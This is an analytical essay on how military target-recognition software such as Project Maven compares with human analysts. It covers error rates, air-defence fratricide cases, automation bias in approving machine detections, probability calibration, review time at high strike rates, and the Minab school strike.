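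In Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), a human-rights specialist lists misidentification among the main dangers of autonomous weapons, while accepting that people make the same kind of error. One reason to worry even when average error rates are equal is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, which soldiers seldom do.

### People and detectors on the same images

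Most public comparisons concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in other imagery. All the figures below are old.

| Period | Task | People | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week into the first combat trials | People, vehicles and types of building | No figure | About 80% |
| By 2024 | Tanks, in several kinds of imagery | 84% | About 60% |
| By 2024 | Tanks in snow | No figure | 30% |

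The top row comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. The other two come from the Kyiv Independent's *NYT* article on Maven in Ukraine, which cites Bloomberg. Telling a vehicle from a building is easier than recognising a tank, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent does not mean that Maven got worse. The snow figure shows that Maven depended heavily on conditions, but soldiers may also have done worse in snow.

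According to War on the Rocks, the 84 and 60 percent figures come from the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and are the most recent public test data. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2022. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says NGA's models should “meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance”, but gives no scores.

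In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says practised drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, sometimes from as few as three pixels, but the early algorithms could not. In one early case, Microsoft reduced the task to two classes, people and vehicles, which didn't help distinguish a fighter from a child. Her sources said that after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the improved system found Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. That suggests progress, but her account of these finds doesn't include misses or false alarms.

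People also miss every target in images they never look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Suppose analysts have time for 5 percent of the images and targets are spread evenly. At 84 percent accuracy, they would find about 4 percent of all targets, while a detector with 60 percent accuracy that searches every image would find 60 percent. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a US think tank, calls the continued reliance on people for imagery analysis a “strategic vulnerability”. The volume of images is a strong argument for using detectors to screen satellite images, but it does not apply to a gunner who is already looking at the target.

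Analysts and the detector could both examine every image, with a report from either one counting as a detection. Together they would find 94 percent of the tanks if their errors were independent, but only 84 percent if the detector found none that the analysts had missed. This arrangement would also combine their false alarms.

Finding more objects does not necessarily reduce harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night raid in Syria in 2019 during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers going home, but the US military rejected his claim. On this account, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the dispute was over the judgement that it was a threat.

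Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also examines results in Somalia, using records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm there. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

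Most of that increase reflects the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5, and the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes, chance could produce differences this large. President Trump had also just designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore do not show that Maven caused the deaths, and they do not support the claim that it made strikes safer.

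### Three aircraft that people and machines misidentified

Militaries usually answer concerns about a detector's errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The best-known cases in which that person did not prevent a disaster come from air defence. Those systems followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data, but they divided the work between computer and crew much as newer systems do.

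| Case | Information available | Classification | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, Iraq, March 2003, two killed | The friend-or-foe signal failed, and the Patriot battery's communications equipment was still in transit | The Patriot computer took the jet for a missile aimed at air defences | The crew accepted the computer's recommendation and fired in self-defence |
| US Navy F/A-18, Iraq, April 2003, one killed | A radar aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot did not link that report to its own track | The computer took the jet for a ballistic missile | The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired seconds later |
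| Iran Air Flight 655, Persian Gulf, 1988, 290 killed | The airliner was near a commercial airway while the USS Vincennes faced aircraft and gunboats | The ship's crew took the airliner for a threat | Overloaded commanders fired |

The Tornado account comes from Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The board blamed a combination of factors, including the classification rules, the firing rules and the battery's autonomous operation. The F/A-18 account comes from CNA, and the airliner account from CNAS.

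In both Patriot cases, the radar detected a real object and the computer then misclassified it. A crew with the missing information could have corrected the Tornado's misclassification. In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot operator had information that identified the jet as friendly but didn't look at it.

The Patriot crews had expected heavy missile attacks. According to a Defense Science Board report that Brookings cites, the first 30 days instead brought nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a lower false-alarm rate than almost any learned detector achieves in published tests. But there were so few missile attacks that Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every four or five of them.

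CNAS uses the Vincennes to argue for more automation, since software that combined the data better might have spared the commanders from overload. That is plausible, but fifteen years later the Patriot computers did combine and classify the data, and the crews trusted them too much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the 2003 shootdowns, concluded that people are “very poor” at watching an automatic system and stepping in when it fails. The Army's manual now requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode. They still usually engage ballistic missiles automatically, because there is so little time.

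### Approving what the machine has found

*AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in which an AI program searched satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank, and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. People usually picture human checking this way, with several attentive people reviewing one target.

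Checking is harder when reports arrive constantly. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, compares such work to operating the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Its error messages were so frequent and so rarely meaningful that operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

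These are individual accounts, so they show that overreliance happens but not how much it raises the error rate. A calculation with invented rates illustrates the possible effect. The road detector in the earlier example made 590 reports, 95 of them real targets and 495 false. Suppose a reviewer who studies an image without seeing the machine's answer rejects 80 percent of false reports and wrongly rejects 10 percent of real targets. When the machine's box and label appear first, the reviewer studies only some of the reports and approves the rest.

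| Share of reports the reviewer really studies | False reports caught | False reports approved | Real targets approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 99 | 86 | 46% |
| Half | 40% | 297 | 90 | 23% |
| One-tenth | 8% | 455 | 94 | 17% |

Without any review, precision is 16 percent. It is almost the same in the bottom row, where a person has approved every target. The reviewer may not notice this, because agreeing with the machine also means rejecting fewer real targets.

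Even the top row may be too optimistic for some errors. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of ordinary false reports may reject a smaller share of those caused by well-made decoys, which deceive people and detectors for the same reason.

Testers can measure whether the machine's label makes reviewers less careful. They could give reviewers 50 known false reports with the label and 50 similar ones without it, mixed with real targets in random order. If the reviewers rejected 40 of the unlabelled reports and 20 of the labelled ones, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the rejection rates would be about 66 to 90 percent and 26 to 55 percent, far enough apart to show a real difference. The test needs several reviewers because one person's answers, like frames from one video, are not independent. If the label makes reviewers careless, the software could ask for their judgement before showing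 it, though this would take more time per image.

Too little trust is also a problem. In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), Work recalls that Israeli troops in 1973 were reluctant to use newly delivered American anti-tank missiles because they had never trained with them. He hopes that validation, demonstrations and training with operators will reveal overreliance before a system reaches the field. This plan is reasonable only if the trials are long and busy enough for operators to get bored or tired.

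### What “59 percent” means to a soldier

Operators must also interpret the probability attached to a report. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, by a military pilot and a data engineer, describes a hypothetical soldier whose small drone finds three men a kilometre away. The software gives a 59 percent chance that they are hostile and lets the soldier investigate further, pass the group to a larger drone or arrange a strike. One soldier may read 59 percent as a coin toss and another as near certainty.

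If the 59 percent figure is well calibrated, 41 of every 100 such groups are harmless. Under the earlier decision rule, a strike at 59 percent makes sense only if a wrongful attack is less than about 1.4 times as bad as leaving a real threat alone. Few commanders would accept that ratio if asked directly. With the penalties used earlier for a second look, the soldier should investigate further at any probability between 10 and 99.5 percent.

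The pilot and the engineer also worry that people will lose trust in a correct forecast when it appears to fail. Many people treated a 70 percent chance of a Clinton victory in 2016 as a certainty, then blamed the forecast when she lost. In the same way, an operator who sees that three out of ten reports with a score of 0.7 are wrong may stop trusting a perfectly calibrated detector. The pilot and the engineer recommend basic training in statistics and a specialist in each unit who can explain the software. Their argument is based on experience and analogy, not on an experiment with soldiers, but the trial with labelled and unlabelled images could test it by also varying the score.

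### How much time is left for review

According to CSIS, the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The software, built by Palantir, shows Maven's detections on a map with other intelligence and lets people confirm the labels. War on the Rocks reports 13,000 strikes in 38 days and a claimed capacity of 5,000 targets a day. In Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director describes an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

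The table converts these rates into time per target. The last column assumes ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each working alone on different targets. The real number of reviewers is not public.

| Rate | Time between targets | Review time per target with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |
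| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

Fourteen minutes is enough to examine an image carefully, but perhaps not to check how a building has been used in recent years. Thirty-six seconds allows little more than a glance. But the strike rate alone does not show how rushed the checks were, because analysts prepare many fixed targets long before a war.

Some of the time that software saves was previously spent on collecting data rather than on judgement. CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, says that before such software, staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on collecting data. If that applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. The new cell would then have at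 most a third as much time for judgement, though it is a hundredth of the size. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, while Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. The exercises support the claim about speed, but without a count of mistakes they provide little evidence about rigour.

Human checks can fail without any known detector error, as in the strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The US military still listed the school's site as a military compound. Former officials cited in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) say that human analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. A US analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019,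 but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

In July, while the Pentagon's inquiry was still open, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reported that commanders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review. In September, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Work on target lists that used to take hours had taken minutes, and nobody from the civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site. None of these accounts includes a claim that a detector misidentified the school.

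Some staff had expected Maven to notice old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir says finding such problems is not its responsibility and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Each side could therefore assume the other was checking. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make the analysts' mistake, and software that compares old and new satellite images might well have flagged the walls. Palantir has since added tools that search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and they have reportedly found some. Commanders will still need to decide who checks the targets these tools do not flag.
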